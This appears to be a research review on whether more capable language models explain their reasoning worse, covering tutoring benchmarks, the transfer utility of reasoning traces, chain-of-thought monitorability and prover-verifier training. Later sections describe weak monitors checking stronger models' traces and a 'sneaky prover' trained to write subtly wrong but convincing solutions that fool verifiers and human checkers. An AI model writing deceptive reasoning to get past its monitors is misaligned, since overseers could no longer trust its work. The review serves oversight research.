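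CogVLM2 scored higher at solving problems but explained them much worse. Liu and colleagues suspect that it had already seen the questions during training. If so, it may have memorised answers without being able to work them out, and would have had little reasoning to explain. The researchers conclude that some problem-solving ability is necessary for good tutoring but not sufficient. The claim that it is necessary is less certain, because ten models are too few to rule out a good tutor that solves problems badly.

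Qwen2-VL-2B had a high solving score but was one of the weakest tutors, averaging 1.68. Training it on pairs of better and worse tutorials raised its tutoring average to 3.35. The same GPT-4o judge chose the better tutorial in each pair and rated the results, so the model may have partly learned that judge's preferences.

Ratings by models need to be read with some care. GPT-4o gave its highest scores to itself and its smaller sibling, though they may have deserved them. Lane and Kageler first tried the small model Phi-4 as the judge. It scored one tutor's replies between 91% and 96%, while a human rater scored them at 61%.

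### A direct test of the link

In *Explain with Visual Keypoints Like a Real Mentor!*, Park, Park and colleagues (2025) tested whether better solvers explain better. They used 997 geometry and graph problems from a teaching platform, each with a solution that adds something to the original picture, such as a dashed line across a triangle. A good explanation had to refer to these additions. In the main experiment, the models received the correct answer and a description of the additions, so they only had to explain the solution.

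In a further test, three models explained each problem without knowing the answer, then answered it based on their own explanation. GPT-4o rated the explanations from 1 to 5.

| Model | Correctness of reasoning | References to the picture | Geometry problems solved | Graph problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.60 | 3.87 | 61% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 2.41 | 2.58 | 35% | 36% |
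| Math-PUMA 7B (for mathematics) | 1.27 | 1.06 | 29% | 25% |

The best problem solver also explained best, and Math-PUMA, the mathematics specialist, came last at both. Math-PUMA taught badly without being good at these problems, which undermines the idea that specialists such as Qwen2.5-Math teach badly because they are so good at mathematics. Park and colleagues found that Math-PUMA often ignored the instructions and just tried to solve the problem.

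However, the design makes a positive link between solving and explaining likely. Each model had to base its answer on its own explanation, so a poor explanation could lower its solving score. One of the ratings was for correct reasoning, so failing to solve the problem could also lower the explanation score.

The main experiment partly avoids this problem, because every model was given the answer. The three models still ranked in the same order, and their ratings were only slightly higher than without the answer. People who rated the explanations for 80 of the problems ranked the models the same way, giving Gemini 4.4 for correctness, Qwen2.5-VL 2.6 and Math-PUMA 1.0. Being told the answer evidently did little to help a model that couldn't work through the solution. An explainer also needs to understand the steps, which a better solver is more likely to do.

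### What the learner could do afterwards

The most relevant measure is whether the explanation helped. Shi, Liang and Xu (2025), in *EducationQ*, had 14 models teach a student simulated by the language model Llama 3.1 70B. The student first answered 1,498 difficult multiple-choice questions in subjects from law to physics and got 47.7% right. For each question, a teacher model saw the student's reasoning and whether the answer was correct, and the two exchanged five rounds of messages. The student then answered the question again.

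| Teacher | Improvement in the student's score (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6.1 |
| OpenAI o1-mini | 5.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 1.2 |

These eight teachers span the full range of results. Llama 3.1 405B is larger and generally more capable than Llama 3.1 70B, but it helped the student little more than half as much. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the strongest models of its time, helped less than the small Llama 3.1 8B. Shi and colleagues conclude that general ability does not predict teaching ability. Their results are the best evidence in these studies that explanations can get worse as problem solving improves.

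The most successful teacher, Llama 3.1 70B, was the same model as the student, which might have given it an advantage. Shi and colleagues checked this by having three of the teachers work with two other student models. Llama 3.1 70B was still the best of the three with each student. One of them, Qwen 2.5 72B, improved more with Llama 3.1 70B as its teacher (8.6 points) than with a copy of itself (4.5 points). But the three teachers didn't include Llama 3.1 405B or Claude, so the check doesn't show whether those models would still have taught less effectively than Llama 3.1 70B with a different student.

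The rules also gave knowledgeable teachers little chance to use their knowledge. They could not see the answer options, were told not to reveal the correct answer, and had to keep each message to about 150 tokens, or roughly 100 words. Their task was to ask useful questions. Education experts who compared conversations about the same mathematics problem found that Llama 3.1 70B asked the student to explain why it had chosen a step, while the 405B model mostly set further calculations. Asking good questions is part of teaching, but an overseer relies on a different skill, which is the system's ability to give reasons for its own answer.

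Some of the student's improvement may have come from the extra chance to think. Llama 3.1 8B is much weaker than the student it was teaching and probably had few facts or methods to pass on, yet the student's score rose by 4.9 points. OpenAI's o1-mini, a strong solver trained for step-by-step reasoning, was the best teacher in mathematics and physics, where reasoning ability mattered most.

A simulated student may also learn differently from a person. Park and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Zachary Pardos and Shreya Bhandari in which mathematics help written by ChatGPT produced learning gains equivalent to those from help written by human tutors. That is reassuring about ChatGPT, but a study of one model can't show whether better solvers explain better or worse.

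### Comparing larger and smaller versions of the same model

Models from different companies differ in training as well as problem-solving ability, so either could explain why one model explains better than another. A fairer test compares general-purpose models of different sizes from the same family and generation. The developer will usually have trained them in similar ways, and the larger ones are normally better at solving problems.

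| Models | Source of the scores | Explanation or teaching score, from smallest to largest |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4B and 27B | Lane and Kageler | 50%, 69% |
| Gemma 4, 4B and 31B | Lane and Kageler | 72%, 89% |
| Qwen2-VL, 2B and 7B | Liu and colleagues | 1.68, 4.13 (out of 5) |
| GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o | Liu and colleagues | 4.71, 4.88 (out of 5) |
| Llama 3.1, 8B and 70B | Macina and colleagues | 0.61, 0.63 |
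| Llama 3.1, 8B, 70B and 405B | Shi and colleagues | 4.9, 11.0, 6.1 points gained |

In every row, the largest model did at least slightly better than the smallest. The only decline is from Llama 3.1 70B to 405B, and the 405B model still did better than the 8B. At most, these comparisons suggest that explanation lags behind problem solving, and in several model families explanation improved a good deal. They give little support to the claim that models explain worse because they solve problems better.

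The sample is small, and most of these models date from 2024 and 2025. Many of the tests also used fairly easy material, such as school mathematics, that any competent adult could follow. Explanations might get worse only when the capability gap is much larger, such as when a system has to explain a research-level proof to someone without the background. The olympiad tested more recent systems on harder problems, and the strongest solver still received the highest mark, but from expert jurors rather than beginners.

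## Whether weaker models can use the reasoning of stronger ones

In the tutoring and olympiad tests, researchers asked models to explain. A model writes a reasoning trace, by contrast, to reach an answer rather than to inform a reader, so a trace that confuses a weaker reader is poor evidence that the model misjudged that reader. But researchers can test directly whether a trace is useful by giving part of it to a weaker model and having that model try to finish the task.

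### Measuring what a trace passes on

Roytburg and colleagues start with a problem that a strong model has solved correctly. They give a weak model the first three sentences of the strong model's reasoning trace, as if the weak model had written them, and let it continue to an answer. They repeat this with the first six sentences, the first nine, and so on up to the whole trace. The main weak models were Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, with about one billion. Without help from the trace, each solved 20% to 27% of the problems in each dataset.

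Transfer utility measures how much a weaker model's accuracy benefits from seeing part of a stronger model's trace. The first-order version is the weaker model's average accuracy across portions of different lengths. Suppose the portions are a quarter, a half, three-quarters and all of a trace, and 1 stands for a correct answer. If the weaker model scores 0, 0, 1, 1, it first succeeds after seeing three-quarters of the trace, and the transfer utility is 2/4 = 0.50. If it scores 0, 1, 1, 1, it needs only half of the trace, and the transfer utility is 3/4 = 0.75. This average doesn't subtract the accuracy the weaker model would have had without the trace.

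Second-order transfer utility measures how evenly the gains are spread along the traces. For each problem, Roytburg and colleagues find the point at which the weak model first answers correctly. They then calculate the entropy of these points, −Σ p log p, where p is the share of first successes that fall in a given part of the trace. If traces are divided into four parts and four problems each first become solvable at a different part, the entropy is 2 bits, the maximum. If all four become solvable only at the last part, it is 0.

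The experiment covered 84,396 traces from 12 models. The problems came from MATH (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and the LSAT (logic puzzles from the American law school admission test).

### Whether the best solvers leave the least useful traces

Roytburg and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.39 between models' accuracy and the first-order transfer utility of their reasoning traces. They conclude that current training produces traces that work for strong models but are opaque to weaker ones. Their clearest example is OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which ranked first in accuracy and eleventh in transfer.

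Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Thinking is an equally clear counterexample, since it ranked third in accuracy and first in transfer. The table averages each model's results over the three datasets, and the last column shows the squared difference between its accuracy and transfer ranks.

| Model | Accuracy | Rank | Transfer utility | Rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 1 | 0.430 | 11 | 100 |
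| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 2 | 0.436 | 9 | 49 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 3 | 0.612 | 1 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 4 | 0.569 | 3 | 1 |
| R1-Distill-32B | 68% | 5 | 0.433 | 10 | 25 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64% | 6 | 0.478 | 6 | 0 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 7 | 0.418 | 12 | 25 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 8 | 0.603 | 2 | 36 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57% | 9 | 0.480 | 5 | 16 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 53% | 10 | 0.440 | 8 | 4 |
| QwQ-32B | 51% | 11 | 0.525 | 4 | 49 |
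| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 12 | 0.451 | 7 | 25 |

The squared differences add up to 334, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 334)/(12 × 143) = −0.17. With only 12 models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.59 in either direction to be statistically significant.

The published correlation of −0.39 is stronger because it treats each model on each dataset as a separate data point, 36 in all, so differences between the datasets also affect it. The models averaged 83% accuracy and a transfer utility of 0.45 on MATH, but 50% and 0.55 on GPQA. This contrast makes the pooled correlation more negative, although it has nothing to do with which model is more capable. Within the datasets, the correlations are about −0.25 for MATH, −0.14 for GPQA and −0.06 for the LSAT. The paper's narrow confidence interval, from −0.42 to −0.36, comes from resampling traces, so it doesn't reflect how much the result might change with different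 models.

The remaining correlation depends on the two GPT-OSS models, which come from one company, and becomes +0.27 without them. Comparing sizes within a family also gives little sign that capability makes traces less useful. GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-OSS-20B have almost the same transfer utility, as do the larger and smaller versions of Gemma 3 and of Qwen3. Transfer utility varies much more between families than within them, which suggests that training style matters more than ability.

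Some of the accuracy scores also look wrong. QwQ-32B scored only 40% on the MATH problems, while the much smaller Qwen3-4B scored 89%. Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, measured QwQ-32B at 80.5% across five mathematics benchmarks, some of them harder than MATH. They let models write up to 32,000 tokens, whereas Roytburg and colleagues set a limit of 8,192, which may have cut off some solutions. If QwQ-32B had matched Qwen3-4B on MATH, the correlation over the 12 models would shrink from −0.17 to −0.08.

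Transfer scores are also biased against accurate models, because each model is scored only on problems it solved, and a model that solves more problems will usually have solved harder ones. Weak readers would do worse on the harder problems even if every trace were equally clear. For instance, OpenReasoning-32B had the highest transfer utility on GPQA, but it answered only 29% of the questions correctly, and those were probably among the easier ones.

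One check supports the opposite conclusion. Some portions of a trace contain the answer, so the reader only has to copy it. When Roytburg and colleagues removed those portions, Kimi fell from first to sixth on MATH and from second to ninth on GPQA. The corrected scores, averaged over the three datasets, have a correlation with accuracy of −0.37, more than twice as strong as before. The correction somewhat penalizes a model that reaches an answer early and then checks it, because the later portions, which help the reader most, are discarded. Without the GPT-OSS models, the corrected correlation is also close to zero, at 0.09.

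A very accurate model can leave traces that are hard for weaker models to continue, as GPT-OSS-120B did on all three datasets. But these data don't establish that better solvers generally leave less useful traces.

### Length and what training rewards

Trace length predicts transfer much better than accuracy does. Its correlation with transfer is 0.68 in the pooled data, and within individual datasets it is 0.83 for MATH and GPQA and 0.69 for the LSAT. On MATH, traces averaged 581 tokens for GPT-OSS-120B, 2,164 for Kimi and 4,471 for OpenReasoning-32B. Half of a long trace usually contains more finished steps than half of a short one, so the reader has less left to do.

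Longer traces had lower second-order transfer utility, with a correlation of −0.91. The points at which problems first became solvable were spread widely in short traces but bunched together in long ones, probably near the start, where a long trace gives the reader many chances to succeed. An even spread is therefore not obviously good, since it would be better for the reader to succeed early on every problem.

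Roytburg and colleagues attribute the GPT-OSS models' terseness to training for efficiency. The cause is then a lack of reward for clarity rather than the curse of knowledge, and the terseness need not get worse as models improve.

Existing reward models are unlikely to encourage models to write reasoning traces that weaker models can use. A reward model scores outputs during training, and the model being trained learns to produce outputs that score higher. Roytburg and colleagues tested three reward models on 1,761 problems that all 12 models had solved, so that correctness could not affect the comparison. The correlations between reward and first-order transfer utility were between −0.09 and −0.05. Training against a weaker checker is one way to encourage more usable traces.

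### Problems beyond the reader's own ability

An overseer most needs help with problems it can't solve alone. Transfer utility mixes these with problems the reader could have solved anyway, so Li and Goyal chose mathematics problems that a model solved at most once in eight attempts. They then gave that model the first 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of a stronger model's trace.

On a set of problems that were too hard for all ten models tested, no model solved more than 9.2% when given part of a stronger model's reasoning. On problems chosen separately for each model, the models solved 27% on average, but 19% of the partial traces already contained the correct answer. Models sometimes rejected a correct answer in the trace and continued with incorrect reasoning. They did no better with traces from the model whose outputs they had been trained on, so an unfamiliar style can't be the whole explanation.

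Coding results looked much better, with success rates of up to 47% on the shared problems, but most of the partial coding traces already contained the answers.

These figures are discouraging for explanation-based oversight, but continuing someone's work is harder than checking it. A student who can't finish a half-written proof might still follow every line of the complete one. The strong models also did not adapt their traces to the reader, so a deliberate explanation might have helped more.

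Li and Goyal also tested whether models could ignore unhelpful reasoning. They interrupted a model's correct solution with part of a reasoning trace about a different problem. AM-Thinking-32B, the best of 15 models at mathematics, then reached the right answer only 33% of the time on problems that all the models could normally solve. Qwen3-1.7B, which scored 60% on the benchmarks against AM-Thinking's 83%, did so 98% of the time. Making an overseer better at solving problems therefore won't necessarily make it better at reading other models' work.

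### Whether useful traces are easier to check

Roytburg and colleagues gave weak models complete reasoning traces and asked whether the reasoning was correct, which is a monitor's usual task. Some of the wrong traces were strong models' own mistakes on problems that most of the models had failed. For others, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro inserted a subtle error into a correct trace and carried it through to a wrong answer.

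Precision is the share of rejected traces that were wrong, and recall is the share of wrong traces that the monitor rejected. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two. The table gives the correlation between each measure and the transfer utility of the model that wrote the traces, with Phi-3-Mini as the monitor.

| Dataset and type of error | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, inserted | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.85 |
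| MATH, models' own | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| LSAT, inserted | 0.82 | −0.32 | 0.66 |
| LSAT, models' own | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| GPQA, inserted | 0.77 | −0.36 | 0.06 |
| GPQA, models' own | −0.31 | −0.69 | −0.71 |

In mathematics, traces that were easy to continue were also easy to check. Phi-3-Mini rejected 81% of the traces that DeepSeek-R1 got wrong itself, but only 35% of those that GPT-OSS-120B got wrong. Some of this difference may arise because each model failed a slightly different set of problems. When errors were inserted instead, the problems were more alike and the rejection rates were much closer, at 83% for DeepSeek-R1 and 77% for GPT-OSS-120B.

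The pattern also varies with the monitor. With OLMo-3-7B, a somewhat larger model, transfer utility correlated with F1 at 0.84 for inserted mathematical errors but only 0.14 for the models' own mistakes. Llama-3.2-1B checked mathematics no better than chance, so its results are weak evidence about the traces. Roytburg and colleagues caution that their findings do not show that raising transfer utility would make a model easier to monitor.

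In the logic puzzles with inserted errors, high-transfer traces mostly made the monitor less likely to reject correct work and did not help it catch mistakes. Phi-3-Mini found only 24% to 42% of the inserted errors, whichever model wrote the traces. In prover-verifier training terms, high-transfer traces improved completeness but not soundness.

On GPQA, the graduate science dataset, Phi-3-Mini's checking was barely better than chance, and once Roytburg and colleagues controlled for trace length, transfer utility no longer predicted any monitor's performance. A reader can redo the arithmetic in a trace but can't use the trace to confirm a fact the arithmetic relies on, such as a boiling point. Yet GPQA also had the highest average transfer utility of the datasets. A weak model can build on a fact it can't verify, which helps when the fact is right but is dangerous when it's wrong.

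### Learning from a stronger model's traces

Developers often train small models on reasoning traces from larger ones, which is called distillation. If strong models' reasoning is too advanced for weaker models to follow, small models should learn more from the traces of moderately capable models than from those of the strongest.

Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, found this for the smallest students. They trained models of different sizes on solutions to the same mathematics problems. They compared solutions from a teacher with 3 billion parameters with those from a teacher with 72 billion. Separately, they compared short and long traces from two teachers with 32 billion parameters each. The scores are averages over five mathematics tests.

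| Student (Qwen2.5) | Small teacher | Large teacher | Short traces | Long traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20.4 | 16.9 | 19.5 | 14.8 |
| 1.5 billion | 33.0 | 32.2 | 34.2 | 27.0 |
| 3 billion | 39.4 | 39.7 | 43.4 | 40.3 |
| 7 billion | 42.3 | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 |
| 32 billion | 53.0 | 59.5 | 59.3 | 73.0 |

The student with 3 billion parameters no longer did worse with a large teacher than with a small one. It still did worse with long reasoning traces than with short ones, whereas the largest student did much better with long ones. Training the 3-billion-parameter student on one part long traces to four parts short ones raised its score to 45.9, higher than with either kind alone. A small student that already specialised in mathematics also did better with advanced material than a general model of the same size, so background knowledge seems to matter as well as size.

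Small models therefore did better when they read long traces but worse when they were trained on them. The tasks differ because a model reading a trace only has to finish the solution, whereas a model trained on traces has to learn to produce all of it. A small model may learn to write "wait" and try another approach without being able to tell when another approach is needed. Li, Yue and colleagues found that training on long traces or on a large teacher's traces mainly changed the model's use of such stylistic words.

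A later study weakens the finding about teachers. In *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026) repeated the experiment and also tested the students before training. Most students got worse, whichever teacher's traces they were trained on, so the original comparison mostly shows which traces did less damage. The original comparison also used only problems both teachers solved, which removed the extra examples a stronger teacher could have provided.

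Kajitsuka and colleagues then chose reasoning tasks on which small models had more to learn. When they compared large and small teachers, training reliably helped on 11 tasks, and eight of these showed signs that the smallest students learned better from the weaker teacher. When they compared long and short traces, only two of ten tasks showed such signs. When one teacher was much better than the other at a task, its students did at least as well as the other's. But the advantage of stronger teachers came mainly from providing more correct solutions, rather than from better reasoning in each one.

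*Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) summarizes more recent research that supports a limited version of the original claim. Small students learn better from short solutions and don't always gain from the strongest teacher. This gives developers training very small models a reason to try several teachers, but it is weak evidence that weaker readers in general can't use strong models' reasoning.

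### Traces that look unreadable, and traces that only look readable

Nobody can check a reasoning trace that has turned into gibberish. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (A. Jose, 2025) reported that this happened often with DeepSeek-R1. GPT-4o rated the illegibility of the model's traces on difficult science questions, with higher scores for less readable text, and the average score was 4.30.

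Much of this came from a faulty set-up. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *r1 cot illegibility revisited*, ran the same code with a different company hosting the model, and the average score fell to 2.28. About 20% of the original traces had scored 7 or more, but none of the new ones did. R1 also answered more questions correctly, and its error rate on the questions that had produced the worst gibberish fell from 78% to 48%. Jose accepted that poor hosting had contaminated the results, and added that the rater had sometimes marked reasoning as illegible when it was only hard to follow. Jose still thinks that a model might make some use of text that people can't read, but the R1 results are no longer good evidence that capable models drift into gibberish.

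Other ratings suggest that ordinary traces are very readable. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro score traces from 0 to 4 for legibility and coverage. Legibility measured whether the person who set the task could follow the text, and coverage measured whether the text contained all the reasoning that person would need to reach the answer. They included only traces that led to correct answers on hard problems. Converted to percentages, GPT-OSS-120B's scores were 99.7% for legibility and 96.7% for coverage, and DeepSeek-R1's were 99.2% and 98.1%.

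R1 and GPT-OSS-120B have similar scores here, although R1 ranked third in transfer utility and GPT-OSS-120B eleventh. The two measures are based on different readers. Someone who asks a graduate chemistry question may well know enough chemistry to fill a gap that Phi-3-Mini could not. Emmons and colleagues also designed their ratings to help people spot a model planning something harmful. A reader can easily understand a sentence in which the model plans to trick a user, even if algebraic steps are missing elsewhere.

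The rater, Gemini 2.5 Pro, might be subject to the curse of knowledge, since it has to estimate what a less capable reader could follow. Emmons and colleagues checked that its scores fell when they encoded a trace, mixed in other languages or removed an important step. But a rater that detects a missing step may still fail to detect one that is too difficult for the intended reader. To test this, researchers would have to compare the ratings with how well real readers follow the traces.

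People find R1's traces harder to follow than its ratings imply. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) showed 100 people one of four kinds of reasoning about when events happened. On a five-point scale for whether they could follow each step without confusion, people gave R1's traces 3.46, summaries of those traces 4.54, and simple traces that a program had generated from the relevant facts 4.84. Yet R1's traces were the most useful for training three of the four small models tested, and the simple traces were among the least useful. A trace that helps a weak model may therefore not suit a human overseer.

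Readers can also follow every sentence of a trace without learning which ones matter. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured a step's importance by restarting a model 50 times from just before it and 50 times from just after. A step that matters should change how likely the model is to reach the trace's final answer. In one geometry solution, two similar-looking steps mentioned a possible mistake. One made no difference, while the other raised the chance of reaching the final answer from about 52% to 94% because it uncovered a wrong sign.

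Language models that read the traces were poor at picking out the important steps. Training helped them a lot with solutions that ended in a wrong answer, but much less with correct ones. Mathematicians had a similar complaint about OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof.

Du and colleagues also found a possible reason why stronger models might write less useful reasoning traces. They compared Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. In 25% of its solutions, the smallest model was more likely than not to reach the correct answer from the first step onwards, compared with 39% for the largest. A model that has nearly solved a problem before it starts writing has less need to write out the decisive steps, and a weaker reader may be unable to fill them in.

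## Training a model to explain to a weaker checker

If strong models leave out steps because ordinary training mostly rewards the right answer, changing the reward is more important than teaching the models more about their readers.

### What happens when only the answer counts

Kirchner and colleagues trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school word problems, using reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. They rewarded the model only for correct answers. It became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer because it solved each problem in several ways. Late in training, the solutions were largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right.

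Contractors then had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. They reliably judged solutions from before the training, but were slower and less accurate with later ones. The decline was greatest on problems the model could not reliably solve, which are the ones that most need checking. Longer solutions are also harder to check in 45 seconds, so the contractors may have struggled partly because they had more to read.

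Rewarding a model only for its answers makes its reasoning less clear on some tasks but not others. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained small models this way on 40 kinds of puzzle. They deleted the answer from each piece of reasoning and had another model, GPT-4o-mini, guess it twice, once from the reasoning alone and once with the question as well. If the two guesses agree, the reasoning is probably complete enough to understand without the question. With a 3-billion-parameter model, agreement fell on 17 of the 40 tasks. On a task that involved rearranging a grid of numbers, the model became more accurate while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan. Agreement reliably rose only where accuracy had improved by more than 50 percentage points.

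GPT-4o-mini is stronger than the model whose output it was reading, so its failures suggest that steps were missing rather than too advanced for the reader. Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, found a similar problem with a weaker reader. They gave a smaller model the first 70% of a solution and had it complete the rest. Late in answer-only training, the smaller model succeeded less often, even though the accuracy of the model being trained held steady.

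### Completeness and soundness

To reward clarity, developers need a definition that a program can score. Let x be a problem and z a written solution that ends in an answer. Let c(x, z) be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let v(x, z) be the verifier's verdict, from 0 (reject) to 1 (accept). The model that explains is the prover, and h(x) is the solution it writes when it tries to help. Kirchner and colleagues require two properties:

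- **Completeness:** for every x, c(x, h(x)) = 1 and v(x, h(x)) = 1.
- **Soundness:** for every x and every prover s of the same kind as h, if c(x, s(x)) = 0, then v(x, s(x)) = 0.

A useful verifier must both accept correct work and reject incorrect work (soundness), since accepting everything would meet the first requirement and rejecting everything would meet the second. Soundness is limited to provers of the same kind because the verifier only has to avoid being fooled by systems like the one it is checking.

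This version of completeness also requires the prover to solve every problem. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) drops that requirement. The prover may get problems wrong, but the verifier must accept its correct solutions (if c(x, h(x)) = 1, then v(x, h(x)) = 1). This version is closer to the ordinary idea of explaining well.

The two kinds of failure have different consequences. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) analyses a system in which a learned verifier checks a model's reasoning step by step. The chance that the system returns incorrect reasoning equals the chance of a soundness mistake. A completeness mistake only makes the system more likely to answer "I don't know". The curse of knowledge mainly threatens completeness, so with a strict overseer it leads to wasted work rather than accepted errors.

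### The game between prover and verifier

Kirchner and colleagues train for both properties with a game that they adapted from earlier work by Cem Anil and others. They split a set of problems with known answers in two, so that the prover and the verifier never train on the same ones. Each round then has three steps:

1. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. Its examples come from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds.
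2. The prover learns to write solutions that the new verifier finds convincing. A single model plays two roles, assigned at random. In the helpful role it should be right, and in the sneaky role it should be wrong.
3. The new solutions, including the sneaky ones, join the verifier's examples for the next round.

Both models restart from their original state each round, so only the verifier's examples carry over.

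The reward depends on V′, the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for the batch. If V′ is above zero, the reward is V′ when the solution suits the role and −V′ when it doesn't. If V′ is zero or below, the reward is −1 whatever the answer. The scores in this table are invented.

| Solution | V′ | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and clear | 2.0 | 2.0 | −2.0 |
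| Correct but hard to follow | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Wrong but plausible | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Wrong and clumsy | −1.5 | −1.0 | −1.0 |

The second row creates the pressure to be clear, because a correct solution gets no reward for being correct if the verifier finds it unconvincing. In the helpful role, it even gets less reward than a convincing wrong solution. Kirchner and colleagues deliberately put convincingness first, although their theory assumes that a solution that suits its role always gets more reward than one that doesn't.

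They also tried a reward that put correctness first, and it worked less well. They suspect that the helpful and sneaky solutions developed different styles, which let the verifier tell them apart without checking any mathematics. A very small model could distinguish the two throughout training with this reward, but with the reward in the table, it could hardly do so by the last round.

In theory, the game has the right equilibrium. Kirchner and colleagues prove that the game is in equilibrium exactly when completeness and soundness both hold. They assume that the prover can be any function from problems to solutions, and that it responds as well as it can after the verifier commits to a strategy. If the verifier accepted even one wrong solution, the sneaky prover could gain by writing it. Real language models are much more limited than the players in this proof, and training may end well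 short of the equilibrium.

### Whether people could check the results

Kirchner and colleagues trained the prover to convince a small model, but over successive rounds human contractors also judged its helpful solutions more accurately and more quickly. By the end, they judged the helpful prover's solutions about as well as the original model's, although the trained prover solved substantially more problems. These results come from 15,983 judgments by 75 people, with the same 45-second limit for each solution.

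This result counts against the view that explanations get worse because models get better at solving problems. Training improved accuracy under both rewards, but solutions became hard to read only when clarity was not rewarded. However, the problems were easy and had fairly standard solutions. The contractors could have solved most of them with a little more time, so the capability gap was small.

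The evidence about deliberately wrong solutions is weaker. It comes from a pilot study in which ten people saw the rounds in order over about a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected the results. They caught a fairly high share of the sneaky prover's errors, but fewer in later rounds. Some of those errors were subtle. In one problem, a gallon of paint covers 400 square feet and the walls total 1,150. The sneaky solution sets up the correct division but gives the result as 3.25 instead of 2.875, which rounds up to four gallons instead of three. Another solution from late in training treats November as having 11 days.

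One would expect a decline because, unlike human readers, the verifier trains on the latest tricks every round. The method therefore produces a robust verifier and a clearer explainer, but also a model practised at misleading people. Kirchner and colleagues suggest using the sneaky solutions to train models that look for errors.

### How weak the checker should be

A verifier can be too weak for this method, even when the aim is to write for weak readers. The method worked with verifiers that had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's training compute. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the provers were both weak and hard to read. One prover, asked how old somebody's father was, wrote at length about defining "useful concepts" and concluded that he had paid 385 dollars. A verifier this weak may be unable to check mathematics at all, in which case passing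 its check would have little to do with being clear.

When the verifier was as large as the prover, accuracy was high but legibility was poor, and the verifier did not become harder to fool over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model similar to itself. They can't rule out badly chosen training settings as the cause of the results at either extreme of verifier size, and the human ratings for the equal-sized verifier come from the flawed pilot.

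Within the workable range, larger verifiers were harder to fool. When Kirchner and colleagues trained new provers solely to deceive the verifiers, those with a hundredth of the prover's compute resisted every attack after the first round. Some attacks still succeeded until the fifth round against verifiers with a thousandth of the prover's compute.

### The legibility tax and a separate translator

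The clearer prover solved fewer problems than the one Kirchner and colleagues trained only to be correct. Kim and Lee put the rates at about 60% and 80%. This loss is called the legibility tax. At those rates, an overseer who insists on checkable work would give up a quarter of the correct answers the model could otherwise produce.

Some of the legibility tax may arise because the model uses the same text to reason and to explain, so requiring that text to be brief and clear also limits how the model can reason. Kirchner and colleagues expected that the tax might shrink or vanish if one model solved the problem without that requirement and a second turned its working into a readable solution.

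Kim and Lee built such a system. They first trained a solver, based on Llama 2 7B, solely for correctness. They then trained a translator, based on the same model, to rewrite the solver's solutions for a verifier with 1.5 billion parameters. In its honest role, the translator had to keep the solver's answer. In its sneaky role, it was given the correct answer and had to argue for a different one.

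The solver answered 57.0% of the test problems correctly on its own and 56.9% with its translator. Kim and Lee's own version of the older game, in which one model did both jobs, reached 22.3%. They caution that this model could not reason before writing its proof, which may explain much of its poor score. They also stopped its training after four rounds, when the sneaky prover could no longer catch up.

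The translator's accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because its instructions included the solver's final answer and told it to end with that answer, which it did 99.8% of the time. It is harder to tell whether readers can check the translations, and Kim and Lee did not test this with people. They report that the translations became shorter and more structured, and that the sneaky translator took longer to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first. Legibility improved little when they used an even smaller verifier, with half a billion parameters.

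One of their examples suggests that shorter translations were not always clearer. A library lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, and the solver has to find the total. It correctly works out 3 × 42 = 126 and 42 + 126 = 168. Before training, the translator kept both steps. After eight rounds, it left out the second step but still gave the answer as 168. The sneaky translation had almost the same steps and gave the answer as 126. Someone who followed only the written steps would find the wrong answer better supported than the right one.

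Lee and colleagues avoid the tax in some cases without a translator. They cut the model's solution at a random point between 30% and 90% of the way through and have a smaller model finish it. The model being trained gets a reward of 1 if the smaller model reaches the right answer, plus a reward of 0.1 for its own correct answer and another for proper formatting. This resembles using transfer utility as a training goal rather than as a measurement.

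| Model and test | Answer-only training | Training that also rewards use by a weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 family, grade-school problems (Kirchner and colleagues) | about 80% | about 60% |
| Llama 2 7B, one model, grade-school problems (Kim and Lee) | 57.0% | 22.3% |
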